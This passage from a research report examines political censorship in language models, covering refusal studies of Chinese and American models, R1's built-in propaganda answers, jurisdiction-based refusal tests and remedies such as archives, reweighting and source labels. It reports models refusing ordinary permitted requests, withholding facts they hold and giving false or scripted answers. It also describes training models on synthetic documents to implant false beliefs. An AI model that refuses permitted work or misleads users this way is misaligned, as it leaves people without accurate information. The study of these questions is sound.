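None of these signs is conclusive. A model trained on no text about a subject will often make something up, so a flat refusal suggests a developer's choice more than missing text. But developers also train models to say when they lack information, so "I have no information about that" could have either cause. A developer can also train a model to recite an approved answer, which looks just like an answer learned from slanted text.

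A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to politics, for example if the user asked for help with something dangerous. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests whether politics is the cause by disguising the political content of requests. If the model then refuses less often, it was probably reacting to the politics.

### Chinese and American models compared

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, generally in 100 separate conversations each. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese-language Wikipedia pages China had blocked individually. When they asked in Chinese, the models refused at these rates:

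| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models (United States) | 0% to 2.8% |

Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between the languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If a shortage of Chinese text were the main cause, GPT-4o should have done poorly in Chinese too, but it refused nothing. The Chinese models should also have done much better in English, where reports on these subjects are plentiful.

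This points to deliberate restriction but doesn't rule out gaps in the training data. A Chinese developer that follows the country's rules on training data may leave out foreign reporting in every language, and its model would then lack that information in English too. That would still be the developer's choice, but about which text to train on rather than which questions the model refuses.

Thirty of the questions concerned less sensitive topics, and on these the Chinese and American models differed much less. Pan and Xu conclude that weaker technology, different customers or a different culture can't fully explain the overall gap, since those should affect every topic. This argument is less effective at ruling out missing text as the explanation. They confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about it. Chinese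 text is also easy to find on topics that censors leave alone, so a lack of training text on the sensitive topics could produce the same pattern.

Pan and Xu's count of refusals may also include replies where the model lacked the information, because they searched short replies for "I do not know" as well as phrases such as "I cannot" and "sorry". Still, some refusals are hard to explain by a lack of text. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, a popular tourist site. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have triggered the refusal.

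The cause of the wrong answers is harder to identify than the cause of the refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model trained on no text about Liu might produce this answer, but so might one whose developer had trained it to avoid the real answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models.

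ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits the idea that regulation made developers stricter, but this is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say that their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

They also saw signs of filtering outside the models. Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the conversation. A language model only produces text, so other software must have erased the conversation.

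### Restrictions inside the model

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, and run it without DeepSeek's filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report that the restrictions remain in such copies, so they must be in the model's weights.

They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 answered 97.3% of these prompts with a stock response praising China or stating its official position, and refused the rest outright. Because they kept only prompts that R1 censored, the collection can't show how often R1 censors prompts. So they also wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored every question on 66 of those subjects.

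R1 typically skipped its reasoning when it gave a censored answer. Missing text would not explain this, since R1 normally reasons before it answers. A better explanation is that the model learned during post-training to give a fixed kind of reply on certain subjects.

A model can learn such a habit from very few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model from Alibaba on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. It also censored answers on other sensitive Chinese subjects. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers could therefore pass on some of that censorship by accident.

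These results show that R1 learned to avoid certain subjects, but not how much it knows about them. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for withheld knowledge by comparing R1's reasoning with its final answers. They asked it in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on 646 topics of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. For 12 topics, they got only an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the question but the final answer contained none. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China.

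This is good evidence that R1 identified the subject and then changed it. It is weaker evidence that R1 had learned facts that it left out of its answer, because the keywords came from the question and R1 could have repeated them without having learned anything more about the subject.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "oversight" were more common in V3's answers. But two models may express the same reasoning in different words, so this doesn't prove that R1 removed anything.

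Asking the same question repeatedly is a better test of knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The models' answers were usually false but occasionally correct. For instance, one model's answers about Uyghur culture usually said that the government protected it, but sometimes described the restrictions on it. A model is very unlikely to produce specific, documented facts by chance, so the knowledge must have been in the model. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that Qwen3 often got wrong, so their results don't show how common such falsehoods are overall.

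Some models give information in one language and withhold it in another. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of his sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. A model may be unable to recall in one language what it learned in another, as Oji and colleagues found with Persian, but that should produce vague or wrong answers in Chinese rather than refusals.

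### When refusals fall but control does not

Counting refusals can badly understate how much a developer restricts a model. Frank asked successive Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and had a Gemini model score the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Communist Party talking points):

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
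| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

The newest model's answers followed the official line most closely, but an auditor who counted only refusals would rate it the freest. The numbers are small, since 25% of 16 questions is four refusals, and Frank warns that the scores are rough. His screening of other models shows how misleading small samples can be. The Chinese model Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than similar Western ones when tested on eight questions, but the gap was 9 points with 32 questions.

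Chinese models also differ greatly from one another. When human reviewers read answers to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese, they judged 88% of the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B accurate and none propaganda. For Qwen2.5-7B, they judged 3% accurate and 94% propaganda. Both developers could draw on the same censored Chinese web, so gaps in that web are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Changing only the country

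Comparisons between companies always leave some doubt, because companies differ in many ways. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each model requests for help with peaceful, lawful political activity that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Each request concerned Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns.

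Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even if the aim was to support the government. King and colleagues found the same priority among China's censors.

A lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for this result, since planning a petition campaign in Beijing takes little more knowledge than planning one in Atlanta. However, a model could have learned from ordinary text that organising in Beijing is risky. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know at which stage of development the restriction arose.

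Liu and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American developers was much less clear. The Chinese models' extra refusals, as a share of requests, were 18.4 percentage points higher for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when Liu and colleagues reassigned the country labels in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The political requests asked for help with things like manipulating elections, which any developer might want its model to refuse, so we can infer little from this result about the factual questions that Pan and Xu asked.

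### Before and after post-training

Another way to separate text from later choices is to compare a base model, which has only had pretraining, with the finished version. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of small models from American, French and Chinese developers. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. For disputes involving China, they calculated

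s = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer, averaged over both orders of naming the countries. A score of 0 is neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is close to even. The finished version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction its developer's home country would suggest. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. With only seven pairs, this could be chance, and only Qwen clearly favoured China after post-training.

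Bladon and Bent's title overstates their evidence. They left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and similar subjects, where censorship has removed the most text, and their invented disputes tested attitudes more than knowledge. They also acknowledge that a base model might have a slant that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

Other research suggests that base models do have political leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the political balance of training text and models' positions on eight policy issues, for most base models as well as for finished ones. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, every version of the model had the same post-training, so the differences between their answers must have come from the added text. Pretraining can therefore slant a model by itself, and post-training can then strengthen,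 hide or reverse the slant.

### Ten models and ten governments

The clearest evidence from outside China comes from the Oversight Board's refusal test, which covered ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board compared its five restrictive jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

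In each place the Board picked four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. It made seven requests about each target. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for yes-or-no opinions, and two involved violence. It repeated each request five times, in English and from an Australian internet address, and got 13,524 responses. It switched off the cloud services' optional safety filters, so those filters can't explain the refusals.

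The average refusal rates for flyers and limericks, 14% for the permissive group and 34% for the restrictive one, conceal large differences between models. These are the eight for which the Board gives both figures:

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
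| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Missing text doesn't easily explain the results in this table. Most of these developers probably train on much of the same English-language web, yet three of the models showed almost no gap. The two Google models presumably share more training text than most pairs, but they behaved very differently from each other.

### Critical views that a model won't put on a flyer

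Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. Yet whenever it answered the question of whether to support an authority in a restrictive country, its answer was no, usually on human rights grounds. Its reasoning about the Chinese Communist Party mentioned repression in Xinjiang and Tibet and limits on the press. The model had clearly learned these criticisms, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it refused to put them on a flyer.

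Overall, the models refused 41% of requests for opinions about both groups of countries. When a model answered that there were no good reasons to join a protest, the Board counted the answer as favourable to the government. That label is misleading, because someone who detests a regime might also advise a friend to stay at home for safety. Of the 232 "no good reasons" answers about restrictive countries, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 about permissive ones.

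The DeepSeek models were an exception, because their opinions of China were favourable. DeepSeek-V3 took the Chinese authorities' side in all 60 of its answers about them, and R1 did so in 84% of its 56. R1 took the Turkish authorities' side in only 2% of its answers about them, so a general reluctance to criticise restrictive governments can't explain the favourable opinions of China, though slanted text or deliberate training could.

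### Do the refusals follow the law?

Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté or criminal penalties almost every time the Board asked it for a flyer against the king of Thailand or Cambodia, although those laws did not apply to a user in Australia. If the model's explanations are accurate, which the Board doubts, a speech law could affect a model without removing any text. News reports about people jailed for insulting the Thai king teach a model that criticizing him is dangerous, and if its developer has trained it to avoid harm, the model may then refuse to write such criticism.

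But the refusals matched the laws only loosely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer the Board requested against Turkey's President Erdoğan, although Turkey was in the restrictive group. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan has a free press, so neither its laws nor a shortage of reporting is a likely cause. Its dispute with China may make the subject seem sensitive.

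The explanations were also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every flyer against Xi, the King of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince, sometimes on the grounds that it made no such material about any political leader. It then made all the flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and King Charles.

Concern for users' safety might explain part of the gap. Each flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and handing out an anti-government flyer is much riskier in Riyadh than in London. Nearly every model that refused any requests refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. But people can also be imprisoned for writing a limerick in some of these countries, and safety doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan.

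The Board says it can't determine the cause. It suspects that weak associations in the training text explain some of the differences and that the more consistent behaviour comes from post-training. It used only a few prompts, each with a single wording, and chose the ten jurisdictions itself. It estimates that the odds of refusing critical material were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a wide confidence interval of 2.75 to 27.1. The five restrictive countries also differ from the others in many ways besides their speech laws, so the study can't show that the laws caused the difference.

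Developers' published policies explain some of the variation between models, but not the gap between countries. According to the Board, xAI says it aims to "maximize" users' control, which fits Grok's willingness to write every flyer. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. That could explain why the Claude models often declined to give opinions about any government, but an even-handed model should not refuse flyers about some leaders and write them about others. All six companies tell their users not to break local laws, but the Board could not tell whether any company had also trained its models to follow the laws of the countries they write about.

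## Can better data correct the gaps?

Better data could probably teach a model recorded facts and could reduce the influence of official text, but it can't recover accounts that nobody wrote. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of text, because nobody seems to have trained a model on rescued journalism and checked whether its answers became more accurate.

### Rescued archives

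The most direct remedy is to add suppressed text to the training data, and journalists and volunteers have already saved a good deal of it. The figures below come from the Digital Preservation Coalition (a charity), GIJN's *A New Digital Archive to Preserve an Investigative Legacy in Central America*, Protos' *Free speech activists defy China by porting Apple Daily to the blockchain*, and Human Rights Watch's *Silenced in China* (2020).

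| Collection | Size |
|---|---|
| Russian Independent Media Archive | More than 7.5 million articles from 150 outlets |
| Central American Independent Media Archive | More than 500,000 documents from 11 outlets |
| Copies of *Apple Daily* on the storage network Arweave | About 4,000 articles |
| Terminus 2049, which saved censored Chinese articles | More than 600 articles |

Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX to state scripts. The Russian archive has more than twice that many articles, but crawlers may already have copied some of them because some of its outlets still publish. Terminus 2049 saved about one article for every 5,000 of the matched Chinese documents.

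A small collection might still affect a model's tone. Waight and colleagues shifted a small model's answers with 6,400 scripted articles, not many more than the number of *Apple Daily* articles on Arweave. But that model had previously seen very little Chinese. Models may also need more repetition to learn facts than to pick up a tone, since they often fail to recall facts that appear in only a few documents.

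Suppressed text can come from state media as well as dissidents. In Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers say internet archives are fast disappearing*, the campaigner Lu Jun says he can no longer find any trace of his group's early actions against discrimination. Chinese state media had reported some of them, and many official websites had reposted the reports. A developer who collected only exile newspapers would miss articles like these.

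Foreign court records could fill other gaps. If a company bribes a minister and is prosecuted abroad, the judgment may describe the payments in detail, based on evidence a judge has tested. But such records exist only for cases with a foreign connection, and few disputes in provincial courts have one.

A developer who can read an archive doesn't necessarily have permission to train on it. China Digital Times says in *A Note about Sources* that copyright prevents it from posting news articles in full, and it asks anyone who wants to republish its own posts in full to contact it first.

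### Giving official text less weight

A developer can also leave the corpus's gaps alone and reduce the influence of official text. In pretraining, this means multiplying each document's contribution to the loss by a weight:

L = −Σ_d w_d Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here w_d is the weight of document d. A weight of 0 deletes the document, and a weight of 0.1 makes ten copies of a script count as one.

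The developer first has to find the official text. Ahmed and colleagues urge developers to remove sanitized text from their training data, and their classifier was 91% accurate at recognising it. That accuracy is less useful if official text is rare. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 documents are official and the classifier is right about 91% of both kinds. It would catch 27 of the official documents but also flag 87 of the other 970, so about three-quarters of the documents it removed would not be official.

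Phrase matching makes fewer mistakes of this kind. Research assistants saw signs of copying in most of the borderline pairs they checked. But phrase matching finds only text that resembles a script the developer already has. Waight and colleagues also tried a broader collection of 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and almost 90,000 transcripts of China's main television news programme. This matched more documents about football and the weather, which state media also cover. A developer who removed every match would therefore lose some ordinary news.

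If adding scripted news makes a model's answers more favourable to the government, leaving it out should make them less favourable. This is an inference, because Waight and colleagues did not test a commercial model trained without such text. Removing scripted news probably wouldn't eliminate the slant, since general Chinese web pages also made a model's answers more favourable in their experiment.

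Removing praise also doesn't restore missing facts. In the two-ministries example, deleting the state's 600 articles still left 85 acts of misconduct unreported. Deletion may also remove useful facts, since official text is often the only source for who runs a county court or when a law took effect. Giving official text a low weight is therefore safer than deleting it.

The developer also needs to do this before pretraining. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that the influence of particular training text is hard to remove afterwards without damaging the model.

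### Translating the reporting or the question

Oji and colleagues found that most facts a small model had learned in English did not carry over into Persian. A developer could therefore translate foreign and exile reporting into the affected language and train on the translations. This should help most where English-language reporting is plentiful but the local press is under pressure, as in Turkey.

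Nobody seems to have tested whether translated text can fill the gaps left by suppressed news. Machine translation tends to be worst in languages with little text online, which may need it most. A translation also covers only the subjects the original covered, so a Turkmen edition of the foreign press would still contain little about Turkmenistan's ordinary courts.

It is cheaper to translate the question than the corpus. Ahmed and colleagues tested a version of this by asking their questions in English and telling the models to answer in Simplified or Traditional Chinese. They then looked for the same signs of censorship as when they asked in Chinese:

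| Measure | Models with a difference when asked in Chinese, out of 7 | When asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4 | 6 |
| Censorship classifier | 4 | 3 |
| Word associations | 3 | 0 |

They conclude that asking in English reduced the bias in most models but did not remove it. The results are mixed, since more models showed a difference in sentiment. Waight and colleagues add that if companies translated questions internally, the gap between answers in different languages might disappear, but the influence of powerful institutions on the training text would remain and be harder for auditors to detect.

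### Labelling sources

A developer could keep official text and tell the model where each document came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of it during pretraining, then leaving the addresses out in a final phase so that the model also works without them. This improved models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also steer the finished model's answer.

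The addresses seem to help mainly by grouping documents by source. A model might therefore learn that documents from a ministry's website share a point of view, even if nobody labels them as official.

Other labels have helped less. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, but labels for quality or topic didn't noticeably speed up training. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels did worse than models trained without them when the prompt was short, as questions to chatbots often are.

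The most relevant experiment concerns countries rather than governments. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on English-language news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They asked each question twice, with a different country in the prompt each time, and checked whether the model's preference moved towards the right answer both times.

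| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

These are modest gains, and most of the improvement at the larger size came from the size itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues also left one continent at a time out of the training data, models predicted news from that continent less well, with or without labels. Labels can help a model organise the reporting in its corpus, but they can't replace missing reporting.

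Labels based on web addresses would often hide the origin of state text, because most of the documents that matched Chinese government scripts came from unrelated websites. A developer could use phrase matching to add a second label, such as "resembles a government script", but whether a model would learn to discount such text is an open question.

### Teaching the missing facts directly

A developer who knows which facts are missing can train a finished model on documents that state them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a model holds facts learned this way. They used false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, to be sure the model had not learned them earlier.

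For each fact, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended it when another model argued against it. They also checked whether the fact looked like a true one in the model's internal activity.

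The training often passed all three tests, except with claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. A minister's conviction for bribery is plausible, so a model should be able to learn it this way. Stating a fact in the prompt worked much less well, because models often abandoned it when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the benefits of training without a new training run for each fact. They trained one small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the start, and then put new facts in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated a new fact as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model.

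But when a user claimed that authoritative sources disagreed, it was still more likely to back down than a model trained on the particular fact. Someone who had read only the official account of a scandal might well make that claim.

Both methods have worrying side effects. When Sutradhar and Roger trained separate models on one false fact each, the models became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Training on true facts might do less damage, but Sutradhar and Roger did not test this. The models also made up evidence for the facts they had learned. This is more serious for an accusation of bribery, where the model could invent a witness or a payment, than for a cake recipe.

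Someone who rescues one article about a bribe would need another model to write the rest of the 40,000 documents. The more versions that model writes, the more likely it is to add a detail that the journalist never reported.

### Searching instead of remembering

A chatbot can also look up the missing facts when it answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data that left out a subject, and the models could still use facts about it given in the prompt. But the answer then depends on what the search finds.

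FDD, an American advocacy think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts and told them to cite their sources. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that 57% of the responses cited state-aligned media. FDD's experts decided which outlets counted as state-aligned, and they included Al Jazeera, which the models cited for 52% of the questions. Anyone who considers Al Jazeera independent would get a much lower figure. FDD also says the answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited.

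*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found, more reassuringly, that most of the sources chatbots cited were highly credible. Both findings can be true, because a state broadcaster can report accurately on most subjects and still avoid criticising its own government.

A developer could have the model judge its sources before answering. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that, in a small trial, this raised a model's score on a truthfulness test from 85.03 to 85.19. The gain is tiny, though the test wasn't about state media. A model may also misjudge its sources. When FDD asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets from a list, it missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns.

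Searching fails altogether if the search index leaves out the suppressed reporting. The exile newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reported that three Russian search services, Yandex, Mail.ru and Rambler, had removed links to its website. IPI's *Search engine Yandex removes blocked media outlets from search results* describes the same thing happening to Meduza and other independent outlets. Russia's media regulator confirmed that the links were removed because the sites were blocked in Russia.

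Search engines can also misleadingly rank the pages that remain in their index. DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022) compared search engines using a Russian internet address and found that Yandex ranked common Russian disinformation higher than the others did.

A chatbot that searched several indexes from outside Russia could avoid much of this. It would still have trouble reading newspapers that block it. FDD cites a study in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving articles to use in answers.

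### Estimating what nobody recorded

Each of these remedies works only if someone recorded the event. Statisticians who study human-rights abuse can sometimes estimate how many events went unrecorded by comparing lists that different people made of the same kind of event. Biologists use the same idea to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing some fish and then seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

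In an invented example, a human rights group lists 60 police beatings in a province, a church lists 40, and 12 are on both lists. The group therefore found 12 of the church's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the beatings, its 60 cases imply a total of 200. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 are on neither.

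This assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppression can easily make that false. Suppose there were another 100 beatings in a closed military zone where neither the group nor the church had any contacts. The lists and the estimate of 200 would stay the same, but the true total would be 300.

The estimate is too low even if a few of the hidden cases become known. If the group hears of 3% of the beatings in the zone and the church hears of 2%, we would expect their lists to have 63 and 42 incidents, with about 12 on both. That gives an estimate of about 219, still far below 300.

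Other problems push the estimate up. If victims who go to the church tend to avoid the group, the overlap shrinks, and an overlap of 6 would double the estimate to 400. Different spellings of a victim's name can also shrink the overlap by hiding a match. With three or more lists, statisticians can check for some of these problems, but adding lists won't reveal cases that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

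Newspaper reports make poor lists for this purpose because newspapers copy one another's stories and fear the same laws. A hospital's records and an exile group's interviews would be more independent of each other.

The result is a number, so a model can't learn from it who was beaten or why. But a model trained on a report that explained the estimate would be less likely to treat 88 as the total. The report would also need to explain that the estimate could be too low.

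### Objections to correcting the record

Some suppressed text is false, so a rescued archive may contain libels as well as accurate reports. A chatbot could then repeat an accusation against a person who had won a libel case over it. Training the model on thousands of synthetic versions of the accusation would make this worse. Developers could give court judgments more weight than anonymous posts, and keep denials and later rulings in the same document as the original accusation. They should probably not use synthetic documents for accusations that no reliable body has tested.

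Old copies can also undo legitimate protections for private people. A model trained on a copy of *Le Soir*'s archive from before the *Hurbain* ruling could learn the name that the court ordered the newspaper to remove. Removing the names of private people while keeping those of officials would help, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a public figure.

People who rescue censored text risk arrest. Beijing police took Chen Mei and Cai Wei, the founders of Terminus 2049, from their homes in April 2020. Police held the two at an undisclosed location for 54 days before formally arresting them for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", according to Human Rights Watch. The founder of a similar project uses a pseudonym. An old article may also name a witness who could speak safely then but would be in danger now. Repeating the article during training could make a model more likely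 to memorise and reveal the witness's name.

Exile media have their own slant. Many exiled journalists left because of the government they write about and often have to rely on contacts who oppose it. Their reports may be the only evidence of serious crimes, but a developer who gave them a lot of weight could turn a model's bias in favor of a ministry into a bias against it. Adding independent reports on ordinary subjects, such as schools and bus services, would reduce that risk.

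The hardest objection to answer is that somebody has to decide what is missing and whom to trust. FDD wants AI companies to compile indexes of state-aligned media and rank those outlets lower, and wants the US government to set requirements through its purchasing rules. It argues that ownership, editorial independence and press freedom make state alignment fairly easy to judge. Its experts counted the BBC as independent despite its state funding, and many of their other choices are also reasonable.

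But a government that can influence such a list could use it against its critics. China's data standard already directs developers to reject sources with too much forbidden content, and software that excludes propaganda would work equally well against an opposition newspaper. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing the list with the reason for each entry and letting outlets appeal. Leaving the existing corpus alone would also be a choice, because it reflects decisions by censors, publishers and the designers of filters.

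### A fair test of success

A remedy succeeds if it makes a model more accurate, which is not the same as making it more negative. A model that called every minister corrupt, whatever the evidence, would score highly on a favourability test that rewarded less praise.

The paired questions of Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a better design. A tester could ask the same question about two countries where the true answers differ, such as whether a court has convicted a transport minister of bribery since 2015. The model would score only if it got both right. With 100 such pairs, three hypothetical models would do as follows:

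| Model | Individual answers correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers yes | 50% | 0% |
| Knows both answers for 60 pairs, otherwise answers no | 80% | 60% |

The tester should match the countries by population and by how much text exists in their languages, and match the events by how much attention they received. Each pair could contain one country with harsh speech laws and one without. The conviction should be in the country with harsh laws in half of the pairs and in the freer country in the other half. Otherwise, a model could score well just by always giving the worse answer about the repressive government.

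Some questions should concern accusations that a credible investigation disproved, to check whether the model has learned to repeat rumours as fact. Others should cover ordinary facts, such as which court hears tax appeals, to check whether reducing the weight of official text has removed useful knowledge. The tester should ask every question in both the local language and English.

To find out whether the remedy caused any improvement, the tester would need a second model that received the same amount of extra text from the same country, but on unrelated subjects. The test should also include events that the added documents don't cover. If the first model improved only on events in those documents, the developer would have fixed only those gaps.

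Even this test can include only events that somebody documented. In the police beatings example, it could cover some of the 88 beatings on the two lists, but none of the 112 that were on neither.

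## How should a model answer when the record is suppressed?

A model should usually report what is known, state how reliable that information is, and mention that the law restricts reporting on the subject. A user who wanted a yes or no may find this unsatisfying, but a model can rarely justify either when much of the evidence could be missing. Developers' published rules are broadly compatible with such an answer, though government pressure and the risk of lawsuits may lead developers to let their models say less.

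### Is the ministry corrupt?

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether the Ministry of Roads in a certain country is corrupt. Accusing officials of corruption is a crime there, and the courts enforce the law. The model's training data included hundreds of government articles praising the ministry's new bridges and one foreign newspaper report that auditors could not account for $4 million from a road fund. The ministry denies that anyone stole the money.

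The model could answer in at least four ways:

| Answer | If the ministry is corrupt | If the ministry is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the favourable record | Misleads the user | Right by luck |
| Presume guilt because the state censors | Right by luck | Accuses honest officials |
| Decline | Withholds the audit | Withholds the ministry's denial |
| Report what is known and mention the restriction | Gives the user a lead to follow | Gives the user the denial and no verdict |

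An answer that repeats the favourable articles could contain only true statements about bridges. If it presented those articles as public opinion, for example by stating that people widely regard the ministry as efficient, it would be false, because anyone who disagreed in print would risk prison.

Presuming guilt is no better, because silence is weak evidence of innocence and hardly ever evidence of guilt. A stronger argument for suspicion is that ministries may be more corrupt on average in countries that jail reporters, since officials there are less likely to get caught. Suppose 40% of ministries in such countries have a serious scandal to hide, and each scandal has a 20% chance of reaching readers. If readers have heard of no scandal at a ministry, the chance that it is hiding one is

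0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 35%

A model that called every such ministry corrupt would therefore be wrong about 65% of them.

The audit report is much stronger evidence than the silence, but its strength depends on how often honest ministries get such reports, perhaps because of bad bookkeeping. The chance that this ministry is corrupt rises to 87% if 2% of honest ministries get them, but only to 57% if 10% do. The model probably can't determine which rate is closer to the truth, so it should describe the report and its source and let the user judge.

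The best argument for declining is that a user inside the country might get into trouble over the answer. But a warning about the law would let that user decide whether to continue, while a refusal also keeps the audit from users abroad, who face much less risk. Refusals can also be unfair if a model declines to criticise some governments more readily than others, as most of the models in the Oversight Board's test did.

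The fourth answer might read: "A foreign newspaper reported that auditors could not account for $4 million from the ministry's road fund. The ministry denies any theft. I don't know of other reports, but publishing such accusations is a crime there, so we can conclude little from the lack of reports."

Saying "I don't know of other reports" is safer than saying "there are no other reports", because models often fail to recall facts from their training data. If the chatbot can search the web, it should also look for audits, foreign court records and exile newspapers, in the local language as well as in English.

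A note about censorship could become a smear if a model added it only for governments its developer disliked. A fair rule would be to mention a restriction whenever it is enforced and covers the kind of claim in question. Under this rule, the model would add a similar note about a tycoon in a free country who sues every newspaper that investigates him, but not when a user asks what year a bridge opened.

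The note also shouldn't obscure strong evidence. If a court has convicted the minister of bribery, the answer should start with the conviction. If the president controls the country's courts, the answer should also mention that the conviction may only show that the minister fell out of favour.

### Would a model notice the gap?

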